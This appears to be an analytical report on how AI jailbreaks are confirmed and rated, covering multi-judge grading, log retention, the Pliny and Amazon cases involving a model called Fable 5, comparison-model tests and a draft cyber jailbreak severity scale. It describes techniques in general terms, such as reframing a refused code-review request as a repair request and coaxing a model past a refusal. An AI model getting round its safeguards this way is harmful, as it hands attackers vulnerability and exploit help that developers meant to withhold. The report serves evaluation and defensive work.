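Four of the five judges confirmed between 58% and 67% of the flagged answers, while the fifth, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed only 20%. In an earlier version of the study with three judges, one confirmed at least 99% of the flagged answers, and Franco says it effectively decided the vote alone. The number of votes required also affects the result. In the two kinds of attack that Franco ran in full against all three models, requiring only one of the five votes would have given Fable 5 more than five times as many confirmed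 jailbreaks as requiring all five.

A grader has to read the whole answer, because the opening can be misleading. Some answers begin with "Sure" and contain nothing of use. When Franco read a random selection of answers that all five judges had confirmed, about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, so a grader who read only the opening lines would have marked them as safe. Most of them still gave the attacker the requested content, for instance as a list of manipulation tactics "to recognise".

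Franco's method can remove false successes but can't recover missed ones, because the five judges saw only the attempts that the first grader had flagged as successful. To estimate how many successes the grader missed, someone has to read a random sample of the attempts it didn't flag. Franco also points out that no one has checked the confirmed answers by hand on a large scale, and that the judges may give credit to fluent text that wouldn't work in practice.

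Human specialists can help with that last problem, but their time is expensive, so it makes sense to have automatic graders sort the outputs first and give experts the ones that pass, along with some that fail. In cybersecurity, an expert can often run the model's code against a copy of the affected program. If the attack fails there, the output was wrong, even if it looked convincing. Nobody can safely test instructions for a biological weapon this way, so the grade depends much more on the specialist's judgement. Accuracy alone doesn't establish that an answer adds anything to what other tools offer.

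### Searching the logs

A working technique is more urgent if people are already using it. To find out whether they are, the developer searches past prompts and outputs for similar ones, which it can do only if it has kept them.

Before Fable 5, some of Anthropic's business customers had "zero data retention", meaning the company did not keep their prompts and outputs. The 30-day rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended that option on every platform that offered the models, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Ordinary users of the Claude apps noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

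Anthropic argues that it can't recognise some attacks from a single request. Each of the hundreds of prompts in a Best-of-N attack may look odd but harmless, and the pattern is visible only when they are seen together. The company says the same of state espionage and of campaigns to steal data for extortion. This is a good reason to keep some traffic, though it doesn't show that 30 days is the right period.

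The rules also bar Anthropic employees from reading the data by default. One of a small group of approved reviewers may open a conversation if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* reports that flagged conversations can stay on file for up to two years.

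These rules make a jailbreak harder to check if it is reported late. Anthropic keeps traffic longest when its systems have flagged it as suspicious, so the traces of a jailbreak that evaded all of those systems disappear after 30 days. Unflagged traffic from Fable 5's launch day would have expired around 9 July, eight days after the model returned to the public. If a researcher had reported in late July that a technique worked on launch day, Anthropic could no longer have searched its ordinary logs for it.

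Even a search of complete logs can miss uses of the technique, because investigators can only search for what they know how to describe, and an attacker may have reworded the technique or spread it over several accounts. An empty result therefore doesn't prove that the technique went unused, and its value as evidence depends on what the investigators searched for and which dates they covered. The search can also return harmless cases, such as the reporter's own tests.

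Retention can also discourage outside testing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of its secret questions. An outside team that tests jailbreaks with a confidential set of harmful prompts could have the same objection.

Many companies, especially in regulated industries, objected too. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a different arrangement, which the company announced in September. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse it. Warnings go straight to the customer, whose staff can review them without anyone at Anthropic looking. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 with zero data retention until the new system was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the policy as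 of November, limits this temporary option to customers' internal business applications and keeps the real-time classifiers on.

In August, OpenAI announced a system for monitoring safety without retaining customers' prompts and outputs, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Such systems protect privacy better and may catch ongoing misuse just as well, but they make it harder to review old traffic after a new jailbreak report. A developer can't review traffic that nobody kept, and it is unclear how thoroughly Anthropic could search traffic that customers hold themselves.

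### The Pliny dispute

Pliny the Liberator's claim in June raised most of these problems. Soon after Fable 5 launched, Pliny announced on X that it was "liberated". According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny reported using several AI agents together to get useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, and posted several screenshots. Pliny also released what was supposedly Fable 5's internal system prompt.

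Anthropic examined the examples and gave SecurityWeek these reasons for denying that they showed a jailbreak:

- Some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 at all.
- The outputs that did come from Fable 5 contained only general information that was already public.
- Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused in conversation, which is a long-known weakness of nearly all such models. The classifiers work independently of the model, so overcoming a refusal doesn't disable them.
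- A wider review of recent usage had found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

Some of the outputs quite plausibly came from another model. Questions about hacking or chemistry are the kind that make the Claude apps switch to Opus 4.8, and a method that combines several agents offers more chances to mix up which model wrote what. Anthropic could check this in its own records, but people looking at the screenshots couldn't tell. SecurityWeek's account doesn't say which outputs Anthropic attributed to which model.

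Outsiders had a better chance of checking whether the information was public, because a chemist or a security specialist could compare the visible text with textbooks and websites. But a screenshot may show only part of an answer, and a responsible jailbreaker will leave out the most dangerous part. Anthropic's assessment may have been right, but the company was again evaluating its own product, and SecurityWeek's account includes no assessment by an independent expert.

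Anthropic was also right that getting past a conversational refusal is different from getting past a classifier. None of the three classifiers it announced at launch covered psychological manipulation, so Pliny's output on that subject doesn't necessarily mean he got past one. The answers on cybersecurity and chemistry could show a classifier failure only if they contained something the classifiers were meant to block. The system prompt was even weaker evidence, since Anthropic publishes such prompts itself.

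However, the two sides disagreed partly about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like developing a bioweapon or carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack. Less than three weeks later, it listed the model's training to decline dangerous requests as one of Fable 5's defences, and used "jailbreak" even for techniques that only produce material that is probably harmless. In that broader sense, Pliny may well have found a minor jailbreak.

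The usage review is the hardest part of Anthropic's answer to assess. Fable 5 had been public for only a few days, so there was little traffic to search, and SecurityWeek doesn't say what patterns Anthropic looked for. The finding is reassuring if the search was thorough, but only Anthropic could know whether it was.

Some observers treated the matter as settled anyway. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated without qualification that someone had got past Fable 5's restriction on cyberattacks. One reader thought this referred to Pliny, though Amazon's finding would also fit.

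Independent testers could repeat Pliny's experiment only until the evening of 12 June, when Anthropic took Fable 5 offline. The model came back on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, so a failed rerun would no longer have shown that Pliny was wrong. Under its own rules, Anthropic would also have deleted the launch-week traffic by mid-July, except for any that its systems had flagged or the law required it to keep.

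## Does the output give an attacker anything new?

After confirming a jailbreak, a developer still has to find out whether the output gave an attacker anything new. In the library example, a reader who tricks the assistant into revealing the end of a detective story has got past the safeguards, but gains nothing if an encyclopedia on the next shelf also gives the ending.

Developers check this with a comparison test, in which they give the same task to weaker or freely available models, called comparison models. They don't use a jailbreak on these models, because an attacker who can get the result just by asking doesn't need one. If any comparison model produces the same result, the output wasn't new. If they all fail, the jailbreak probably gave the attacker something beyond the tools already available, which is called a capability gain.

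A fair test gives every model the same code, hints and tools, and a similar number of attempts. Testers have to check the wrong answers as well as the right ones, since a model that reports a flaw in every file will eventually report a real one.

### The same comparison in the classifier's rules

Anthropic also uses this comparison to decide what Fable 5's classifiers should block. The four categories in its July rules reflect how much a request helps attackers compared with defenders. For high-risk dual use, it also matters who is doing the work and with whose permission.

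Work on vulnerabilities can fall into any of the four:

| Request | Category |
|---|---|
| Fix a simple or already identified vulnerability | Benign use |
| Find a vulnerability that other models or tools already find | Low-risk dual use |
| Find a vulnerability that other widely available models can't easily find | High-risk dual use |
| Write an exploit | High-risk dual use |
| Write malware that spreads by itself | Prohibited use |

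The two kinds of vulnerability search differ only in whether other models can find the same flaw. If many models can find it, attackers can already find it too, and blocking Fable 5 would mostly stop defenders from repairing it. If only Fable 5 can find it, a jailbreak gives attackers a flaw that defenders with ordinary tools would probably miss. Anthropic adds that security specialists have long believed defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and discloses it responsibly. But it aims to block Fable 5 from writing exploits even when other models could write them.

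A classifier can't apply the rule about vulnerabilities directly, because it has to classify a request to search a file before anyone knows whether the file contains an easy flaw, a subtle one or none. This is probably one reason Anthropic blocks so many low-risk searches as a safety margin.

### What Amazon's researchers did

Katie Moussouris, who received a copy of the Amazon report privately from Anthropic, has written the most detailed public description of it in a post for Luta Security. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked for repairs instead. The researchers then turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several steps and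 some manual work.

Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic has said how many vulnerabilities the models found. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that the vulnerabilities were in at least four software platforms.

By early December 2026, Amazon had apparently still not published the report. It came closest to discussing the substance in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a post by AWS security chief Amy Herzog from the day the controls ended. Herzog does not describe the finding. She writes that the safeguards' most important purpose is to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research", and that the improved version of Fable 5 gives them no significant new security capabilities, but she doesn't say whether the June version did.

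### Anthropic's test of the finding

Anthropic gave the tasks from the Amazon report to other models and published the results on 30 June:

| Comparison model | Found the same vulnerabilities | Produced the same exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 (Moonshot AI) | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Not stated | Yes |
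| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Not stated | Yes |

According to Anthropic, every model it tested could reproduce Fable 5's one exploit demonstration. It says only that "many less capable models" could find the vulnerabilities, and it names just three of those models. It did not publish the prompts, the number of attempts or the number of false alarms.

Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. It described the behaviour as a borderline case inside the safety margin that involved only routine defensive work.

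That description fits the vulnerability searches better than the exploit code. Under the categories Anthropic published soon afterwards, writing an exploit is high-risk dual use, regardless of how many other models can do it. But defenders sometimes need exploit code, because trying the attack again is a good way to check a repair. The scripts Moussouris describes had this purpose, and the "demonstration" in Anthropic's account may be one of them.

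Anthropic did not mention exploit code in its first public statement, on 12 June. It described only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had already read a report that it believed was the basis of the order, so it may have considered the exploit code too trivial to mention. The later test suggests that the code was easy to write. But Anthropic may instead have learned of the code only during its later review with Amazon and the government. Either way, anyone who relied on the first statement would have had an incomplete idea of what Amazon had found.

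### Moussouris's assessment

Moussouris thinks the report described ordinary defensive work, which she calls "Defense Oriented Prompting" (Ma, 2026, *'It's not a jailbreak'*). In her view, defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and Fable 5 did what it was supposed to do. She also argues that any attempt to block this behaviour would make the model worse at defence. Anthropic's new classifier partly supports this claim, since it stops the technique but also flags more harmless coding requests.

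The technique was a jailbreak by the usual definition, because Fable 5 refused one request and then did much the same work in response to another. Moussouris's actual objection is to the claim that the work was harmful. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that attackers could use the work too, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

Her opinion deserves weight because she has long experience in the field and appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. She told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose her, and nobody without a copy of the report can check her reading of it.

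Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. They wrote that Anthropic's strongest models are good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi could review code similarly. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement from a group that helped draft the letter, adds that inspecting and repairing code is not inherently offensive. According to Moussouris, her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report. Their letter is therefore good evidence of what security professionals could already do with AI, but it can't confirm Amazon's findings.

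### The officials' view

White House adviser David Sacks thought the jailbreak was serious because Fable is, in his words, "Mythos with guardrails" (mjtsai, 2026, *Export Control for Fable and Mythos*). If the guardrails fail, he argued, people who shouldn't have Mythos's advanced cyber capabilities can get access to them. He also said that a bypass allowing someone to operate a cyberweapon could hardly fail to be serious (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*).

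Sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed access to portions of Mythos that threatened national security. An administration official said other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they did not exceed Mythos's level.

No official has published an output from the report that a weaker model couldn't have produced. A narrow jailbreak exposes only part of what the safeguards block, though Sacks seems to assume that one gap exposes all of it. Moussouris's account and Anthropic's test both suggest that the researchers had gotten the model to do only simple tasks.

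But Anthropic's test doesn't fully answer the officials' argument, because Mythos-level models are more capable than earlier ones. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the earlier Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 are less capable however someone prompts them, whereas Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards. A technique that gets the same results from all three models on an easy task might get much more out of Fable 5 on a harder one.

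### What a matching result leaves open

The demonstration shows only the minimum that the technique can extract from Fable 5. When other models match the demonstrated outputs, that proves those outputs were not new, but the technique might still extract others that those models can't produce.

The exploit demonstration is especially weak evidence because even Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, could write it. The models differ clearly on harder tasks. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can break cryptographic schemes, Haiku 4.5 solved none of the 49 tasks, Opus 4.8 solved 36 and Mythos 5 solved 42. Mythos 5 broke four schemes that no other Claude model in the comparison broke.

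The gap between models can be much wider in writing exploits. ExploitBench measures how far models can turn known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs website code into attacks. Mythos Preview reached the most severe level on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, against one or two for GPT-5.5, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester. GPT-5.5 can therefore match Fable 5 on everything in the Amazon report and still be far behind at writing exploits, which is what officials feared.

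The way testers present a task can change the result just as much. In April, Anthropic had publicised old flaws that Mythos Preview had found in two operating systems, FreeBSD and OpenBSD. Anthropic had given the model whole programs and little more than an instruction to find a vulnerability. Other companies then tried to show how much of this cheaper models could do:

- Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave eight small or cheap models only the relevant piece of code, with some explanation of what it did. Fort works for AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws.
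- For Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, a maker of code scanners gave five models the whole file containing the flaw and ran each of them eight times.
- For Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, another security company ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at a cost of less than $30 per file.

| Test | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Fort | All eight models found it | One found it fully, one partly |
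| Semgrep | No model found it | No model found it |
| Vidoc Security | Both models found it | Only Opus 4.6 found it |

Someone who read only Fort's results could conclude that any cheap model can find the FreeBSD flaw, while someone who read only Semgrep's could conclude that almost none can. Anthropic hasn't said which of these set-ups its test of the Amazon finding resembled. If it pointed the comparison models to the right lines of code, their success would mean less than if they had searched the same files as Fable 5.

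False alarms are another problem. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one recognised every time that the flaw was gone, and three reported a vulnerability in every run. An attacker using one of those three would waste a lot of time on flaws that don't exist. Semgrep's *Mythos* similarly criticises companies that find a famous flaw after someone else has announced it, because it is hard to tell whether their method would work on other code without knowing its rate of false alarms.

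### A more informative test

Anthropic could more directly measure what a jailbreak exposes because it also has Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but without the cyber safeguards. It could give the same tasks to the comparison models, to Fable 5 with the jailbreak, and to Mythos 5.

Suppose there are 40 tasks, of which Opus 4.8 solves 20 and Mythos 5 solves those 20 and 14 more. If the jailbroken Fable 5 solves only the first 20, the technique has probably exposed nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. If it also solves 12 of the other 14, it has exposed most of what the safeguards are meant to protect. Few outsiders could run this test, since it requires access to Mythos 5. Amazon could, as a Glasswing partner, and Moussouris's account suggests that its researchers included Mythos in their tests.

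The tasks would have to be hard enough that Opus 4.8 fails some of them. They should also use code that is new to the models, because a model may recognize a publicly catalogued vulnerability from its training data. The flaws that Amazon's researchers planted avoid this problem, but planted flaws can be easier to find than ones that have survived for years in real software. Recently discovered flaws that are still secret would make a better test, though the testers would have to keep them from leaking.

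Experts should operate the model, because they can tell which of its answers are worth pursuing. Staff at the US National Security Agency (NSA) used Mythos to test the agency's own classified networks. *The Once and Future Fable 4* quotes a commentator's example of such a team, which might know that a router has a published flaw but lack the time or budget to write a reliable exploit. With Mythos, the team can write one fairly quickly.

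The same tests also show how people can overestimate a model. The testers started from inside the isolated networks, where an outside attacker would not normally be, but according to a widely repeated quotation, Mythos broke into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours. Any description of a demonstration should therefore include the access and help the testers had.

Models being compared should get the same budget of time or money. Suppose a cheap model finds a certain flaw in 10% of runs at $1 each, and a stronger one finds it in 80% of runs at $20 each. For $20, an attacker could run the cheap model 20 times and, if the runs are independent, have an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20). The cheap model would then be slightly better value, although the attacker would have to sort through 20 answers to find a correct one.

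Extra software can strengthen a cheap model further. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a system that directs ordinary models through a search for vulnerabilities. Using the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the system found a flaw that Mythos had originally reported in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library. The search took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39. In Vidoc Security's test, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had only partly found the flaw. A comparison that leaves out such software can make a jailbreak look more valuable to an attacker than it is.

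Even this test could miss something a more skilled attacker would find. But if experts with a generous budget failed to get Mythos-level results from the jailbreak, that would be much stronger evidence than eight models reproducing one easy exploit.

### A moving baseline

The comparison also depends on when someone makes it. The UK AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier. A jailbreak that offers something unique now may therefore offer little several months later. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this by rating a jailbreak that finds the famous Log4Shell flaw as far less serious today than in 2021.

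Critics can object that each release makes the next one look safer. Anthropic used Opus 4.8, among other models, to show that the Amazon finding was nothing new. If releasing Opus 4.8 had been a mistake, the comparison would have hidden it.

The right baseline for deciding whether to block a particular jailbreak is today's tools, because blocking it takes away only what attackers can't get elsewhere. Judging whether AI models in general are becoming too dangerous requires a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024. It also matters who controls the comparison model. Anthropic could withdraw Opus 4.8 if it proved too dangerous, but US export controls can't take Kimi K2.7 away from attackers in China. Kimi's success is therefore the stronger evidence that restricting Fable 5 would not have kept these results from those attackers.

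### Who chooses the comparison

Anthropic chose the eight comparison models for its test, and five of them were Anthropic models. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because one widely available model that produces the same result is enough to show that the result isn't new, whichever other models are tested.

The choice of task gives a developer more room to influence the result. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested how many IDOR flaws each model could find. These flaws can let a user open other people's records by changing a reference to them. Mythos came 15th out of 17, behind an open-weight model that cost $4.29 per run. Semgrep cautions that it graded Mythos by a different method. A developer that wanted to make Mythos look ordinary could still choose this test, and a government that wanted to make it look uniquely dangerous could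 choose ExploitBench.

An outside body such as CAISI could choose the tasks and run the comparison itself. CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, but Anthropic doesn't say whether CAISI repeated the comparison with other models.

### Speed and scale

An attacker may also gain from getting many results quickly, even if other models could eventually produce each one. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of the 423 security flaws that Firefox's makers fixed in April 2026, more than they had fixed in the previous 15 months. Comparing models on one flaw at a time could show that a cheaper model can spot many of them, without measuring the value of having so many at once. Speed also matters because attackers try to use a newly published flaw before everyone has installed the fix.

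The advantage varies greatly with the software being tested. In cURL, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, Mythos found only one minor vulnerability. The security company XBOW considered Mythos a major advance in finding flaws, but thought GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes because it cost much less.

Testers could measure speed and scale by giving each model the same large codebase and counting the confirmed flaws it finds per hour and per dollar. The manual steps Moussouris describes suggest that Amazon's technique would have been slow to use at scale, but neither Amazon nor Anthropic has said how long those steps took or how easily an attacker could have automated them.

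## How is the severity of a confirmed jailbreak scored?

A developer with limited staff has to decide which confirmed jailbreaks to deal with first, and a jailbreak can be serious in one respect but minor in another. For example, one technique may help attackers a great deal but take a specialist weeks to apply, while another helps them very little but is widely shared on social media.

Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale so that developers and governments could discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. It has five levels: CJS-0 (None, or "Informational"), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it, but gives no exact factor. If the factor were three, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1 jailbreak.

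### The four axes

An assessor scores the jailbreak separately on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, and ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly it could become a real problem. The descriptions below combine Anthropic's July draft with the shorter criteria it announced on 30 June. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the Resilient Cyber newsletter, reproduces the June criteria.

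| Axis | What the assessor looks at | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, give the same result | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | One vulnerability only (scores 0) | Many different targets or types of attack |
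| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and prompting skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential (scores 0) | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be (full score) |

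Capability gain over existing tools is scored from 0 to 4. These tools include other AI models, vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits. False alarms lower the score. If a jailbroken model lists 50 possible flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the three, and the model was supposed to replace that expert.

A jailbreak can also make a model less accurate. *The Jailbreak Tax* describes tests of eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions. Researchers had trained the models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, where answers are easy to mark. Every jailbreak got past the refusals to do mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Newer models may lose less accuracy, but the assessor still has to score the jailbroken model's actual output.

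For breadth, which Anthropic also calls universality, the assessor counts individual vulnerabilities and types of vulnerability. None of the four axes covers how many companies' models the technique works on, although CERT/CC found the two jailbreaks of 2025 more worrying because they worked on so many services.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization both involve expertise, but capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using AI models. If a prompting specialist needs several days to apply a technique, but the resulting exploit would impress a professional hacker, the technique scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. The assessor assumes that the attacker already knows the technique, since discoverability covers how they would learn it.

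*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that discoverability also has a middle step, for techniques that testers can find with ordinary red-teaming. A jailbreak's score on this axis can rise suddenly if someone posts the prompt.

### From four scores to one level

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. But if capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

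Without the zero rule, a simple sum would give some odd results. For example, if all four axes ran from 0 to 4, a popular prompt that gets a model to recite hacking advice from a textbook might score 0 for capability gain and 4 on every other axis, for a total of 12. A secret, difficult technique with the maximum capability gain and breadth, but 0 on the other two axes, would total only 8. The zero rule removes the textbook prompt from the ranking. But if an assessor gave the same prompt a capability gain of 1, its total would be 13, so people have much more reason to argue over the step from 0 to 1 than over any later step.

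In Anthropic's examples, Mitchell reports, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets the highest rating, CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a well-known way of attacking databases, gets the lowest, CJS-0, because common tutorials already contain it.

The provisional level is a floor, which means that the assessor may raise it but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it and allows for others:

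- One output is dangerous enough to require a response by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software. This applies even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer can't fix the problem soon, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability of the model.
- The jailbreak works together with other unfixed ones, and the combination is materially worse.

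The floor keeps a developer from calculating a high severity level and then assigning a lower one. To get a lower level, it would have to argue for lower scores on particular axes. If it published those scores, outsiders could at least see which ones to challenge.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell is a vulnerability in Log4j, a logging tool that many Java applications use. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it to show how the severity level depends on the date. In each of three imaginary cases, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell.

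Anthropic sets two of the cases in December 2021 and assumes that no other tool or model could have found the vulnerability at the time. The jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into a huge number of systems before their owners knew of the danger, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe.

In the third case, someone uses the same kind of jailbreak today. Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is 0. The assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, even if the technique is public and works on the first try.

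The model does essentially the same thing in all three cases, but the attacker's other tools have improved, so a CJS level needs a date. The floor rule presumably applies within one assessment, because otherwise a jailbreak that was severe in 2021 could never drop to CJS-0. Anthropic doesn't say how often a developer should repeat the assessment.

### The Amazon finding on the scale

The public facts about Amazon's jailbreak allow a rough attempt at scoring it as it stood in June:

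| Axis | Public facts | Likely score | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other models reproduced the vulnerability findings and the exploit demonstration | 0 | Yes. Officials believed it gave access to dangerous parts of Mythos |
| Breadth | Fable 5 found several vulnerabilities, reportedly in at least four software platforms, and produced one exploit demonstration | Above 0, but probably low | Yes. Access to large parts of Mythos would mean a higher score |
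| Ease of weaponization | The prompting was simple, but the test scripts took several steps and some manual work | Somewhere in the middle | Not openly |
| Discoverability | Amazon reported the technique privately, but it was simple | Anywhere from 0 to the full score | The draft supports both ends |

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the other three rows don't affect its level. To justify a higher level, officials would have had to identify an output that attackers couldn't get from other tools. With the scale, both sides could have seen which evidence they were missing in June, though that would not have ended the dispute.

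The zero rule has a weakness in a case like this one. An assessor who stops at 0 because other models matched a few easy outputs never assesses the technique's breadth, meaning what else it works on. It is also unclear whether that assessor can still use the discretionary reasons to raise the level.

Discoverability is also hard to score. Anthropic gives the full score to a technique so easy to find that it is effectively public, and 0 to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. In early June, Amazon's technique arguably fit both descriptions. Confidentiality offered less protection after Moussouris and several news outlets described the technique in general terms, so the score should probably have risen that month even though the technique hadn't changed.

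### Comparison with CVSS

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) owns CVSS, according to Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*. The current version, 4.0, covers how easily an attacker can exploit a vulnerability and how much damage would follow.

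The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave Log4Shell a CVSS score of 10 out of 10 (Beraud, 2024). That score is compatible with Anthropic's CJS-0 because the two ratings measure different things. The 10 reflects how dangerous Log4Shell still is on any unpatched computer, whereas the CJS level measures how much a jailbroken model helps an attacker find the vulnerability, and attackers no longer need that help.

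Jailbreaks are harder to score than software flaws, partly because a model's answers vary between attempts, while a software exploit often works the same way every time on the same version of a program. Even a single answer can be hard to grade. In *JADES*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) write that determining whether a jailbreak attempt has succeeded is an unresolved problem, and that existing methods often misread the model's answers. Their method splits a harmful question into smaller questions, scores the answer to each, and combines the scores using weights, so an answer that covers only half the steps can get partial credit. This makes the grading more consistent, but the result still depends on the weights.

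A CJS assessor accounts for some of this variation under ease of weaponization, where a technique that needs many retries scores low. If a script can make the retries, the assessor still has to decide how much human effort they require.

The moving baseline is probably a bigger difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warned in February that capabilities considered advanced today may become common defensive practice (*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, 2026). In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that a model qualifies if it can independently find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems.

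Such a model changes the baseline only by what its safeguards let ordinary users do, so it would be a mistake to lower every CJS score as soon as it comes out. If Astra refuses to write exploits for the public, a jailbreak that gets exploits out of Fable 5 may still offer a large capability gain. Two careful assessors could therefore score the same jailbreak differently if they tested in different months or disagreed about what the public could get from a competing model.

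CVSS also has a history of misuse. The US government long used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines. Resilient Cyber reports that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, has replaced this rule with a decision method called SSVC. Agencies could not tell from CVSS scores alone whether attackers were using a flaw or could reach the affected system. The article also cites research finding that choosing flaws to repair by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

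CJS has similar gaps. None of the axes covers whether anyone is already using the jailbreak, so a developer has to get that from its logs and consider it separately. The assessor also gives the same level whether the model answers questions in a customer-service chat or controls a company's live computer systems. Resilient Cyber argues that companies will have to add this context themselves and expects that most won't, just as most didn't with CVSS.

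### Who settles a disagreement?

The draft names nobody to settle disagreements over the severity level between a developer and a researcher, or between a developer and a government. Developers already dispute the severity of findings from Gleave's organisation, and with CJS they could dispute the score on each axis separately. Resilient Cyber compares letting AI companies run the scale that rates their own models to letting software makers rate their own flaws, though it acknowledges that some software makers already do.

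The history of CVSS suggests separating the job of maintaining the scoring rules from the job of applying them. FIRST maintains CVSS, and other organisations use it to score particular flaws, as NIST did for Log4Shell. A non-profit could take over the CJS rules without having any power to correct a developer's score. An outside scorer would also need the prompts and outputs, and probably access to the model.

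Resilient Cyber proposes that an existing security organisation run the scale, preferably OWASP, which is known for its rankings of software risks. OWASP is already developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by the middle of the year. AIVSS covers AI flaws in general, including tampering with training data. Its founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The article's author is also a founding member, and so isn't neutral about who should run the scale.

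### Cyber only, and no prescribed response

CJS covers only cyber misuse, so a jailbreak that reveals how to make a pathogen has no CJS level, even though it could be far more dangerous than most cyber jailbreaks. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because outputs are easier to test there than in biology. The general idea of capability gain would transfer fairly easily to other fields.

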